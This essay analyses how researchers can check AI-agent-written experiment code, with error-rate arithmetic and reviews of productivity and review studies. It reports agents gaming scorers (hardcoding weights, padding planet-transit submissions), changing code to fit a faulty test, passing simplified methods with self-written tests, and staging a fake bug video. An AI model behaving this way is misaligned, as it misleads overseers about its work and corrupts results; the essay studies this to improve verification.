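A useful record for the probe contains the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the label that the code extracted from it. If a share $q$ of the records is affected by a fault, the chance that $n$ random records include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a large dataset, this gives:

| Records affected | Chance that 50 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
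|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |

At a minute per record, reading 50 records takes less than an hour and reading 299 takes about five hours. The researcher also has to recognize the fault. If they would notice it in only half of the affected records they read, the 92% chance of catching it falls to 72%. If they find nothing wrong in 50 records, up to about 6% of the dataset could still be affected.

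A researcher who chooses records well can read far fewer of them. In the earlier example, the parser read "not deceptive" as "deceptive" and mislabeled 90 of the 1,000 answers. Those 90 were 9% of all answers but 47% of those labeled deceptive. Ten random records from the answers labeled deceptive would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one mislabeled answer.

The same formula applies to runs. If the agent tests 30 layers with one faulty split function, every run has the fault, and carefully checking any one of them is enough. Checking more adds little, because a researcher who misses the fault in the first run will probably miss it in the other 29. A damaged file for layer 3, however, affects only one run in 30. A researcher who checks one random run has about a 3% chance of finding it, and would need to check 29 runs for a 95% chance. An assertion that examines every file is a better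 way to catch a rare fault like this.

### Recomputing the score and reading the code

To recompute the headline number, the researcher needs a file with the true label and the prediction for each test answer. They should count the results themselves instead of calling the agent's scoring function:

```python
p = pd.read_csv("predictions.csv")     # answer_id, deceptive, flagged
assert len(p) == 200 and p.answer_id.is_unique
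print(pd.crosstab(p.deceptive, p.flagged))
```

For the useful probe described earlier, the table shows 12 deceptive answers caught, 8 missed and 10 false alarms. The F1 for deception is 24/42, or 0.57. If the paper reports 0.95, the agent computed the F1 for honesty instead. If the file has only 160 rows, the code dropped some answers.

The researcher can also test the scoring code on two sets of made-up predictions, one clearly better than the other, to check that the better set scores higher. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which agents choose a problem, write the program that scores solutions, and then search for a better solution. In one run, the agents were looking for a sorting network with fewer comparators than the current record of 180. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the ends of the score range in the wrong order, so a worse network with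 186 comparators scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

The system's automated validation missed the mistake, as did an agent whose job was to attack the scorer. Another agent noticed that two reported scores for the record disagreed but didn't find out why. Ganesan now recommends checking that better solutions get higher scores. For the probe, a researcher could confirm in a few lines of code that perfect predictions score higher than labeling every answer as honest.

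Reading the code is slower, but the researcher can start with the lines that create the labels, split the data, choose a layer and calculate the score. The random split is only one line, and only someone who knows about the paraphrases would notice that it looks wrong.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of its field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either one should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the convention. A human reviewer without the relevant knowledge would presumably have the same difficulty.

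Reimplementation takes the most time. The researcher writes their own split and probe from the original request, without looking at the agent's code, and compares the two programs' predictions for each answer. Comparing only the final scores is a much weaker check, because two probes with the same score can make different errors. On 200 answers, two probes with 91% accuracy make 18 errors each, and if those errors fall on different answers, the probes disagree on 36. Giving the job to a second agent saves time, but that agent may misread the request in the same way as the first.

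### What the agent's own notes reveal

Reading what the agent wrote about its work can also help. Each of Ganesan's agents submitted a lab notebook with its solution. Agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, and in two of those cases they had described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

One of these cases came from a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add two 10-digit numbers. The agents reduced the official parameter count to one by turning four of the network's weights into constants in the Python code, and listed this as a "review risk" in their final message. In the other case, an agent searching telescope data for planets wrote in its notebook that extra credit was available for types of event that the scorer didn't cap. It then submitted 240 supposed planet transits based on a single dip in a star's light.

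Ganesan calls reading the notebooks "a cheap detector", but it would have given early warning of only two of these incidents, and four cases are too few to estimate a rate. He was the only operator and did not search the traces systematically, so there may have been other incidents.

These were cases of gaming, in which the agent knew what it was doing. Notes should help in the same way when the agent knowingly makes a substitution, such as using a smaller model because the requested one didn't fit in memory. They are much less likely to mention a silent bug, because the agent hasn't noticed it.

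### Eight scientific-software projects

In July 2026, OpenAI published a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*. It describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which people used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. In all but one, people spent much of their effort deciding what would count as correct and checking whether the agent's work met that standard. The exception was a set of small optimizations whose output had to match the original program's byte for byte.

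The requirements had to be specific. One team moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system can detect, to a different neural network library. The new version had to load the old trained weights and match the old predictions within a small tolerance on 315 test cases. The team that rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, treated any difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations in an estimated average as a failure.

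The tests can also be wrong. In HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data, a check on the balance between the two DNA strands raised a false alarm because of the way it sampled the data. The agents responded by changing the program instead of the check. The same could happen with the probe. If a shuffled-label run gives an AUC of 60% by chance and the researcher tells the agent to fix the problem, the agent may change correct code.

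A test can also miss a bug because its data is too simple. An agent added a sampler to bayesm to explore the plausible values of each parameter in a model. The sampler should take larger steps for parameters with a wider range of plausible values, but the agent inverted the scale, so those parameters got the smallest steps. The first tests passed because all the parameters had similar ranges and the program compensated for the error. The sampler failed only on a model in which one parameter's range was about nine times wider than the others'.

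The MHCflurry team had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, take turns writing and reviewing code. The team found that the agents caught different errors and that switching roles helped when work stalled. But reviews sometimes led the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs, and getting the predictions to match still took "a great deal of questioning and sanity checking by a human". The team didn't measure how many errors the second agent caught or compare the second agent with another copy of the first.

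The report gives few figures for how long the work took. A developer who combined 15 quality-control tools into one program, RustQC, spent days on the initial work and another month making its output match that of the original tools. An engineer spent less than five hours guiding the agent through the main bayesm rewrite. These figures don't separate checking from other work.

All of this evidence is retrospective. The people who did the projects wrote the case studies, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce every result. OpenAI also sells Codex, though it writes in its summary that agents often expressed confidence even when their work contained clear errors. A more important limitation for experiment code is that most of these projects had an older program to compare with, and a researcher building a new deception probe has none.

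### Reading the code or testing it

People disagree about whether anyone needs to read agent-written code. The argument for reading it is that no specification settles every decision. While working, a programmer discovers that one class is rare, that some values are missing or that a calculation is numerically unstable, and each discovery calls for a scientific judgment. If an agent makes those judgments, a researcher who looks only at the results will miss mistakes that don't visibly affect the results. In safety research, a mistake that makes a method look more effective than it is could contribute to the release of a dangerous model, and a scoring bug can hide a method that works.

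Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), argues for heavy testing rather than reliance on code review. He spent about ten years at Centaur, a small processor company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, most of them generating new random tests. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug per year, a better record than he has seen at any software company that relies on review. He estimates that testing took about 55% of the company's effort.

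*The End of Code Review* (2026) favors replacing human inspection with agents. It points out that a human reviewer reads only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history. But the agent can't learn from any of these that the answers are paraphrases if nobody has written that down.

Luu's account is one person's experience. Centaur had as many test engineers as designers, so its record doesn't show that skipping review is safe for a team with less testing. Luu finds that language models write poor tests by default and need detailed direction to write good random tests. He also hasn't found a way for agents to keep improving software quality without outside feedback, such as human input or support tickets from users, and a published probe score has no users who would notice that it is wrong.

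The bigger obstacle is that random tests need an oracle, which is a way to know the correct result. A processor has one, because the definition of its instructions determines what any random program should do, but a new probe doesn't. The researcher can get around this by inventing data with a known answer. For example, they can generate random activations that are similar within each scenario, assign labels to whole scenarios at random, and run the agent's complete program. The correct AUC is 50%, but it will be much higher if the program splits examples at random, because examples from the same scenario will be in both the training and test sets.

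Researchers can also plant a signal of known strength in invented data. Suppose one activation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its average is 1 higher in deceptive answers than in honest ones, and everything else is noise. No probe can then be expected to exceed an AUC of 76%. Invented data takes almost no time to generate, so the test set can be large enough that luck barely affects the result. The bayesm team used this idea to find a second error in the new sampler, which they had missed when comparing estimated averages. They repeatedly chose the true parameter values themselves, simulated data from them and checked where the true values fell among the sampler's estimates.

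Simulated data therefore lets Luu's approach work on much research code, but whoever designs the simulation must know about the paraphrases, just as a reader of the code must. Simulation also can't reveal that the agent loaded the wrong language model or that the judge's labels are wrong, because it replaces the real data.

The field report describes two developers who checked agent-written code in different ways. Philip Ewels, who developed RustQC, compared its output with that of the original tools on real data instead of reviewing the code line by line. Many problems appeared only at realistic scale. James Ferguson, who built a data-compression library called svb, had to read the code at every iteration because the agent kept substituting incorrect, simplified methods, and the tests it wrote for them passed.

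The difference may be who controlled the tests. Ewels built his own comparison with trusted tools, while Ferguson relied on inadequate tests from the agent. Like Ferguson, Luu had trouble with evidence from an agent when he asked Codex to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after a particular change, but when Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser environment.

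For most experiments, the researcher can read the few lines that split the data and calculate the score, and test the rest of the program with simulated data. An agent-written test is worth relying on only after the researcher has seen it fail on a deliberate mistake, such as a random split.

### What people do with agents' code

Measurements of human review mostly come from ordinary software projects, and they record whether somebody looked at the code, not how many faults they found. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from five coding agents. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, the longest of the five. Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those from Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick ones. The waiting time includes nights and time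 reviewers spent on other work, so it doesn't show how long a review takes. Many of the pull requests had no review records, and only 5.4% of Codex's had them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers have been leaving fewer comments per line of code. The decline also appears in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter studied. Reviewers may be reading less carefully, but the line counts include automatically generated files, and an increase in those would also lower the ratio. The study counts a change as reviewed if one person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks, so a quick approval counts as much as a careful reading.

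The small experiment by Queen and colleagues comes closest to measuring quality. The four reviewers without an auditor found only one planted error between them, which gives little reason to expect that an hour of unaided reading will find most of the faults in an experiment.

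## When the time saved exceeds the time spent checking

Checking an agent's work takes hours and still misses errors, so a researcher has to decide whether a check is worth doing and whether the agent saves any time once someone has checked its work. Both decisions depend on the same total of hours, including the hours lost later when an error gets through.

### Adding up the hours

Suppose the researcher writes the deception probe by hand in $H$ hours. With probability $q$, the result contains an error that the researcher hasn't noticed, such as a silent bug. If the error survives, it costs $L$ hours later, for instance because a colleague spends a week building on a probe that doesn't work. On average, doing the experiment by hand costs

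$$H + qL$$

With an agent, the researcher spends $A$ hours on instructions and $C$ hours on checking. The agent's result contains an error with probability $p$, and the check has a chance $d$ of finding it. An error that the check finds takes $R$ hours to repair, and one that it misses costs $L$. The average cost is

$$A + C + pdR + p(1-d)L$$

Only human hours count, because the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. All the values in this example are invented:

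| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Doing the experiment by hand | 16 hours |
| $A$ | Instructing the agent | 1 hour |
| $C$ | Checking the agent's result | 3 hours |
| $p$ | Chance of an error with the agent | 0.3 |
| $q$ | Chance of an error by hand | 0.1 |
| $d$ | Chance that the check finds an error | 0.7 |
| $R$ | Repairing an error that the check finds | 2 hours |
| $L$ | Loss from an error that survives | 40 hours |

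By hand, the experiment takes 16 + 0.1 × 40 = 20 hours. With an agent whose work is checked, it takes 1 + 3 + 0.42 + 3.6, or about 8 hours. If the researcher skips the check, $C$ and $d$ are both zero and the experiment takes 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13 hours. The agent saves time either way, and checking saves another five hours even after counting the three hours it takes.

These are averages, and few individual experiments come close to them. With the checked agent, 70% of experiments contain no error and take 4 hours, 21% contain an error that the check finds and take 6 hours, and the remaining 9% contain an error that the check misses and take 44 hours. After five such experiments, a researcher has a 62% chance of not yet having had a 44-hour one, and could easily underestimate how much time the agent takes on average.

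### When a check pays

Subtracting the cost with a check from the cost without one gives

$$(A + pL) - \big(A + C + pdR + p(1-d)L\big) = pd(L-R) - C$$

The check therefore pays when

$$pd(L-R) > C$$

The check finds an error with probability $pd$. Each error it finds saves $L - R$ hours, because a repair taking $R$ hours prevents a later loss of $L$ hours. In the example, the check takes 3 hours and saves an average of 0.21 × 38, or about 8 hours. If $L$ is below about 16 hours, the check takes more time than it saves.

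The hardest value to fill in is $p$, since no study gives a reliable error rate per experiment. But the researcher doesn't need an exact rate. Solving the same inequality for $p$ shows that the check pays if

$$p > \frac{C}{d(L-R)} = \frac{3}{0.7 \times 38} \approx 0.11$$

so it is enough to know whether the agent makes an error in more or less than about one experiment in nine.

Short checks are worth doing even when much less is at stake. If the researcher spends ten minutes reading the lines that split the data, and this finds only a tenth of all errors, the check is worth the time once $L$ exceeds about 8 hours. Such checks should come first, though they make the longer check less worthwhile by leaving fewer errors for it to find.

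The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct results and each false alarm takes $V$ hours to clear up, the average checking time rises by $(1-p)fV$. With $f = 0.2$ and $V = 2$, the increase is 0.28 hours, which raises the break-even value of $L$ from about 16 to about 18. False alarms matter more when a model does the checking, because clearing them up may then be most of the human work.

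### Exploratory runs and published claims

The loss from an error depends mostly on what people do with the result. In an exploratory run, the researcher may only want to know which of 30 layers to examine next. A wrong answer might waste an afternoon, so $L = 4$. If the researcher publishes the probe as a working lie detector and ten other teams each spend a 40-hour week building on it, $L = 400$.

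The table shows the average time in hours when only $L$ changes. The last column adds a second three-hour check, which finds 70% of the errors that the first missed.

| $L$ | By hand | Agent, no check | Agent, one check | Agent, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 400 | 56.0 | 121.0 | 40.4 | 18.3 |

A three-hour check on the exploratory run takes more time than it saves. For the published claim, using an agent without checking its work takes more than twice as long as working by hand, and the second check saves 22 hours. The unchecked agent is faster than working by hand only when $L$ is below 75 hours, and the second check saves time only when $L$ is above about 50 hours.

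These savings depend on the second check being able to find what the first one missed, which rereading the same code may not do.

When the stakes are high, the comparison depends almost entirely on how many errors survive, rather than on the hours of work. With one check, 9% of the agent's experiments contain a surviving error, compared with 10% of those done by hand. If the check found only half of the errors, the agent's figure would be 15%, and working by hand would take less time on average whenever $L$ exceeded about 234 hours.

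The comparison so far is also unfair to the human, because nobody has checked the handwritten code. With the same three-hour check, the total time by hand at $L = 400$ falls from 56 hours to 31, which is less than the agent's 40 with one check. With two checks, the agent again takes less total time, but only because the researcher spends some of the saved time on the second check.

An exploratory result can end up in a paper without anybody rerunning it, because the researcher tries many versions without checking them and reports the score of one that works well. The result is worth checking at this point, since $L$ has risen from 4 to 400 hours. The error rate has probably risen too. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of a score-raising bug per attempt became 64% for the best of 20 attempts. With $p = 0.64$, the three-hour check saves more time than it takes on average once $L$ exceeds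 about 9 hours.

Some losses can't be measured meaningfully in hours. If a faulty safety result contributes to the release of a dangerous model, extra work afterward can't make up for the harm. A laboratory could instead set a limit on surviving errors and add checks until it meets the limit. To get below 1% in this example, it would need three different checks, each finding 70% of the remaining errors ($0.3 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.008$).

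### What happens if the reviewer catches everything

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used a similar balance for office work. Their benchmark, which OpenAI developed, covers tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks in their analysis, experts needed an average of 404 minutes by hand. In one scenario, an expert tries a model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output isn't good enough. With $M$ for the model's running time and $w$ for the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's, the average time is

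$$M + C + (1-w)H$$

GPT-5 took about 4 minutes per task, reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, at 404 minutes each, the average time per task is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39 times. Dividing the human's time by the model's, with no review or rework, would give a speedup of 90 times.

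The model saves time only if $wH$ exceeds $M + C$, which here requires a preference rate $w$ above about 28%. GPT-4o reached 12.5%, so trying it first would have made the experts slower. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the factors are out of date, but the same calculation applies to newer models.

The formula is a special case of the one for a checked agent. It replaces the instruction time with the model's running time and sets $p = 1 - w$, $d = 1$ and $R = H$. These settings assume that the reviewer catches every inadequate result and then starts over. That is too pessimistic for many bugs in experiment code, which can be fixed without starting over. Correcting a random split, for example, takes a few lines. The formula also omits $L$ because it assumes that no error survives the check, which is too optimistic.

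Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the possibility that the human's own work is inadequate. Their figure of 109 minutes may also be a poor estimate of the time needed to review a single result, because it comes from graders who compared several versions of the same work.

### Measuring the savings in a trial

GDPval's savings were calculated rather than measured by observing people working with the model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial that did observe people working with AI, though on ordinary software. The trial was run at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid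 AI use.

With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Its design is still instructive because it counted much of the time spent checking. Developers recorded their time both before and after another person reviewed the change, so the total includes repairs the reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's own time. The projects had high standards and rarely accepted changes that contained mistakes, with or without AI, so comparing hours was reasonably fair.

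When the developers could use AI, screen recordings showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes. Assuming the same share for a research experiment would be risky, because experiments often have no experienced reviewer and no existing tests.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial of newer AI tools, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

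METR considers these estimates unreliable, for several reasons:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks.
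- Developers who ran several agents, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The first two problems probably make AI look less useful than it is, because they remove the developers and tasks with the most to gain. If AI saves 10% on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half, and the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a 10% saving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore takes the new data as a sign that recent models do speed developers up, and by more than the raw figures suggest.

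Some participants also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. If so, comparing hours doesn't compare equally good work, and it leaves out the number of errors remaining in the work, which matters most for experiment code.

### How an unnoticed bug counts as time saved

Trials are expensive, so METR also looked for a cheaper method. One of its researchers analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher divided the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on them with AI. These time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

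GPT-4o summarizes the agent's steps, and GPT-5 uses the summaries and code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the work. Failed work counts as zero minutes. The study measures the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows of the day in which the person typed at least one message.

The instructions to GPT-5 define success by the user's reaction. Rejecting the output or asking for another attempt counts as a failure, and "user moves to completely new topic without complaint" counts as an implicit success. A researcher who hasn't noticed a silent bug won't complain about it, so the faulty experiment is treated as finished work and its full estimated time is counted as time saved.

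The table applies these rules to the invented probe experiment, which takes 16 hours by hand. Unless stated otherwise, the researcher types something in every ten-minute window.

| What the researcher does with a leaking probe | Hours credited | Hours counted with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on after 1 hour without noticing the leak | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Reads the code for 3 more hours without typing, misses the leak and moves on | 16 | 1 | 16 |
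| Checks for 3 more hours with the agent, finds the leak and repairs it in 2 | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Checks for 3 more hours with the agent, finds the leak and gives up | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The time-savings factor is highest for a researcher who never notices the leak. Finding the leak lowers the factor to 2.7 or eliminates it. The factor doesn't count hours spent silently reading code.

Leaving out surviving errors also makes skipping the check look good on average. In the worked example, the factor is 16/1 = 16 without a check and 16/4 = 4 with one, ignoring repairs. When the losses from surviving errors are included, the total is 13 hours without a check and 8 with one, compared with 20 by hand. The factors are then about 1.5 and 2.5, so checking saves more time.

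METR presents its factors as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain and gives several reasons for caution. The judge tends to count a session as successful when the user leaves without objecting. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, the ones that person wouldn't have made without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. The judge's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the validation covered only 34 human estimates. Several staff members estimated their own daily factors, and all their estimates were lower than the study's.

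The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel saves waiting time, but it doesn't shorten the checks. In the worked example, a researcher can instruct agents for eight experiments in an eight-hour day, or for two if they also check the results.

The seven people work at a research organization, but the transcripts METR used to validate the judge cover general programming, such as adding features and fixing bugs. The factors are therefore better evidence about software than about experiments.

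### What researchers report

A survey by METR (2026) comes closer to research, since 200 of its 349 respondents were researchers, academics or PhD students. Most of the others were software engineers, founders or managers. In responses from February to April 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

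METR expected the gap between how much faster the work was and how much value it added. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project.

A wrong result can have negative value, but respondents can subtract only the errors they have discovered. Someone whose probe has an undetected leak will count the probe as a success, as the judge did with the transcripts.

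METR has doubts about the survey answers. It had earlier found that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who know that finding, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

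OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention by the company's researchers. The figure covers about six months, during which success rates generally rose.

This is evidence about research, although OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure. It still provides little information about checking. An intervention might be a ten-second clarification or an afternoon of debugging, and people may not have looked closely at tasks without one. OpenAI also used an agent to classify the outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. Unverified results would often be in that group.

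According to OpenAI, by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the staff did nothing but check, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Many agent hours go into work that needs no separate check, such as failed attempts or monitoring a run, so this ratio doesn't prove that people are falling behind. But a laboratory with this ratio can't give every result the three-hour check from the example.

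### More output for the same reviewers

One software company's experience shows what can happen when output grows faster than the capacity to review it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

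The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. He and his colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI itself, about 1.5 times in their main estimate. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
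|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

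Changes that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer. This figure measures elapsed time, not working time, so it can't be used as a value for $C$.

The company withdrew no larger share of its changes afterwards than before, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects. The findings are somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, where users complain about bugs. Probe scores have no such users, so a laboratory could have many silent bugs and still get the same results on these measures.

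AI reviewers may not make it much easier to keep up with the volume of code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of software developers based on interviews and a survey, reports that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt AI review.

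*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its authors' agents produced results faster than the authors could review them. It also cites the developers of ScientistTwo, a system that wrote 86 papers. Human reviewers read 33 of them, and the assessment relied mainly on AI reviewers.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to time people as they check agent-run experiments for unintended errors. The available figures cover other parts of the work. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent ran machine-learning experiments over about ten weeks, and a person spent an estimated one to two hours a day overseeing it while it was active. If the agent was active every day, the total is 70–140 hours. But the person was watching for breakdowns and getting the agent going again, which is closer to $A$ than to $C$. The paper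 does not claim that the arrangement was cheaper than a human researcher.

The closest measurement comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which studied deliberate faults. People with AI assistance had 90 minutes per experiment and fully identified 17% of the faults that a human researcher had planted. Accidental errors may be easier to find, since nobody is hiding them. Even at 17%, a 90-minute check would save time overall in the worked example if an undetected error wasted more than about 31 hours.

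A laboratory could collect much of the missing data by logging the hours its researchers spend on instructions, checks and repairs, and noting which checks find an error. The rule for when a check is worth doing depends on $p$ and $d$ only through their product, $pd$, which is the share of checks that find an error. Suppose 20 three-hour checks find 4 errors, and each error takes two hours to repair. Then $pd$ is about 0.2, and a check is worth doing if an undetected error would waste more than about 17 hours, though 20 checks are too few for a precise estimate.

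The log won't show how many errors the checks missed. To estimate that, somebody has to plant known errors in some experiments without telling the people who check them. If the checkers find 7 of 10 planted errors, $d$ is about 0.7 and $p$ is about 0.2/0.7, or 29%. About 9% of the experiments would then still contain an error after the check, if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.
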